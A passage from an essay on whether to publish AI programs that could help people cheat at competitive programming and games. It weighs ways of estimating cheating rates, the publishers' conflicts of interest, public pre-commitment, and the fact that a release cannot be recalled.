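Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users up to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among users who hadn't reached the big in-person contests, those with stronger signs gained about 18 fewer rating points than otherwise expected. This doesn't fit the most alarming guesses about cheating, because their ratings should have risen faster if most of them had also been cheating successfully in rated rounds. But Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, and models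 have improved a lot since 2025.

A random check would give a much better estimate. One contestant suggested to Pan and colleagues that sites hold an "audit lottery", in which some contestants have to explain their accepted programs after a round. If a site interviewed 200 randomly chosen contestants and 10 couldn't explain their code, the true rate would probably be between 2 and 9 percent. Some cheaters would learn to give good explanations, and some honest people would get nervous and explain badly, so this could still underestimate or overestimate cheating.

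To decide whether to release a tool, a team needs to know how much cheating would change afterward. It could estimate this from a platform's records before and after similar tools came out. Even a perfect count of current cheating wouldn't be enough, because widespread cheating could mean either that cheaters already have everything they need or that many people would try anything new.

### Mixed motives

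The people who decide whether to publish usually have something to gain from the decision. Publishing can bring them credit and help them get into a conference. Withholding can protect a product, as it may have done for Pluribus and Mortal, or spare them an embarrassing correction. It can also make a system sound more powerful than it is.

Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from the GPT-2 dispute. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay in releasing the model because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for more openness. He may have sincerely changed his mind about the danger, but he supported publication both before and after, so his estimate of the danger apparently didn't determine his position on publication.

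If all five premises are true, a game company has good reason to withhold its bot even if it also hopes to sell it. The profit motive matters when readers have to take the company's word for a premise. Outsiders can check whether chatbots solve contest problems, but they can't easily judge how well a private program would do on a live site, so there they have more reason to consider what the owner stands to gain.

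Readers can also check whether the restriction fits the stated reason. Fear of cheating explains why a team would withhold a working bot, but not why it would also withhold a table of results.

Letting the platform decide would create a different conflict of interest. A platform suffers from any extra cheating but loses almost nothing when a scientific result goes unchecked, so it will probably favor too much secrecy. Rival researchers have the opposite incentive. A panel with members from both groups would at least hear both sides, but few teams would set one up to decide whether to release a short script.

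An easier safeguard is for a team to commit publicly to what it will publish before it sees its results. A team with a weak or doubtful result has the most to gain from secrecy, but it can't act on that incentive if it has already committed to publishing. It might still have to change its plan if the system turned out much stronger than expected, but it could then explain what had changed.

### A release can't be recalled

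A team can withhold a program now and publish it later, but it can't undo publication. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can stop distributing a model's weights but can't revoke the copies people already have, and users can keep sharing them over the developer's objections.

This is a reason to wait if the team expects to learn something in the meantime. Suppose the team in the invented example can't tell whether publication would add 50 cheaters a month or 5. If the platform could find out within a month, a short delay would probably be worthwhile. But the team won't learn how many people would use the tool just by keeping it private. It has to ask the platform, watch what happens with similar tools, or release a less useful part first. OpenAI took the last approach with GPT-2, publishing the smaller versions before the larger ones.

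The harm from a mistaken release can last longer for some artifacts than for others. A published scaffold can stop working when the site changes its pages, but a trained game program runs on its user's own computer and may stay useful until the rules of the game change.

Moderators can also undo some of the harm by removing a cheater and moving everyone else up, as they did for ink65536, but they can't bring back people who have stopped competing. A commenter on DNR's post noted that the round had drawn only 17,000 participants, and hoped that at least a small group who love the contests would stay.

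Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire the models they offer as services, so waiting can cause permanent losses too. A team that plans to delay its release should therefore save every output and verdict as it runs the test.
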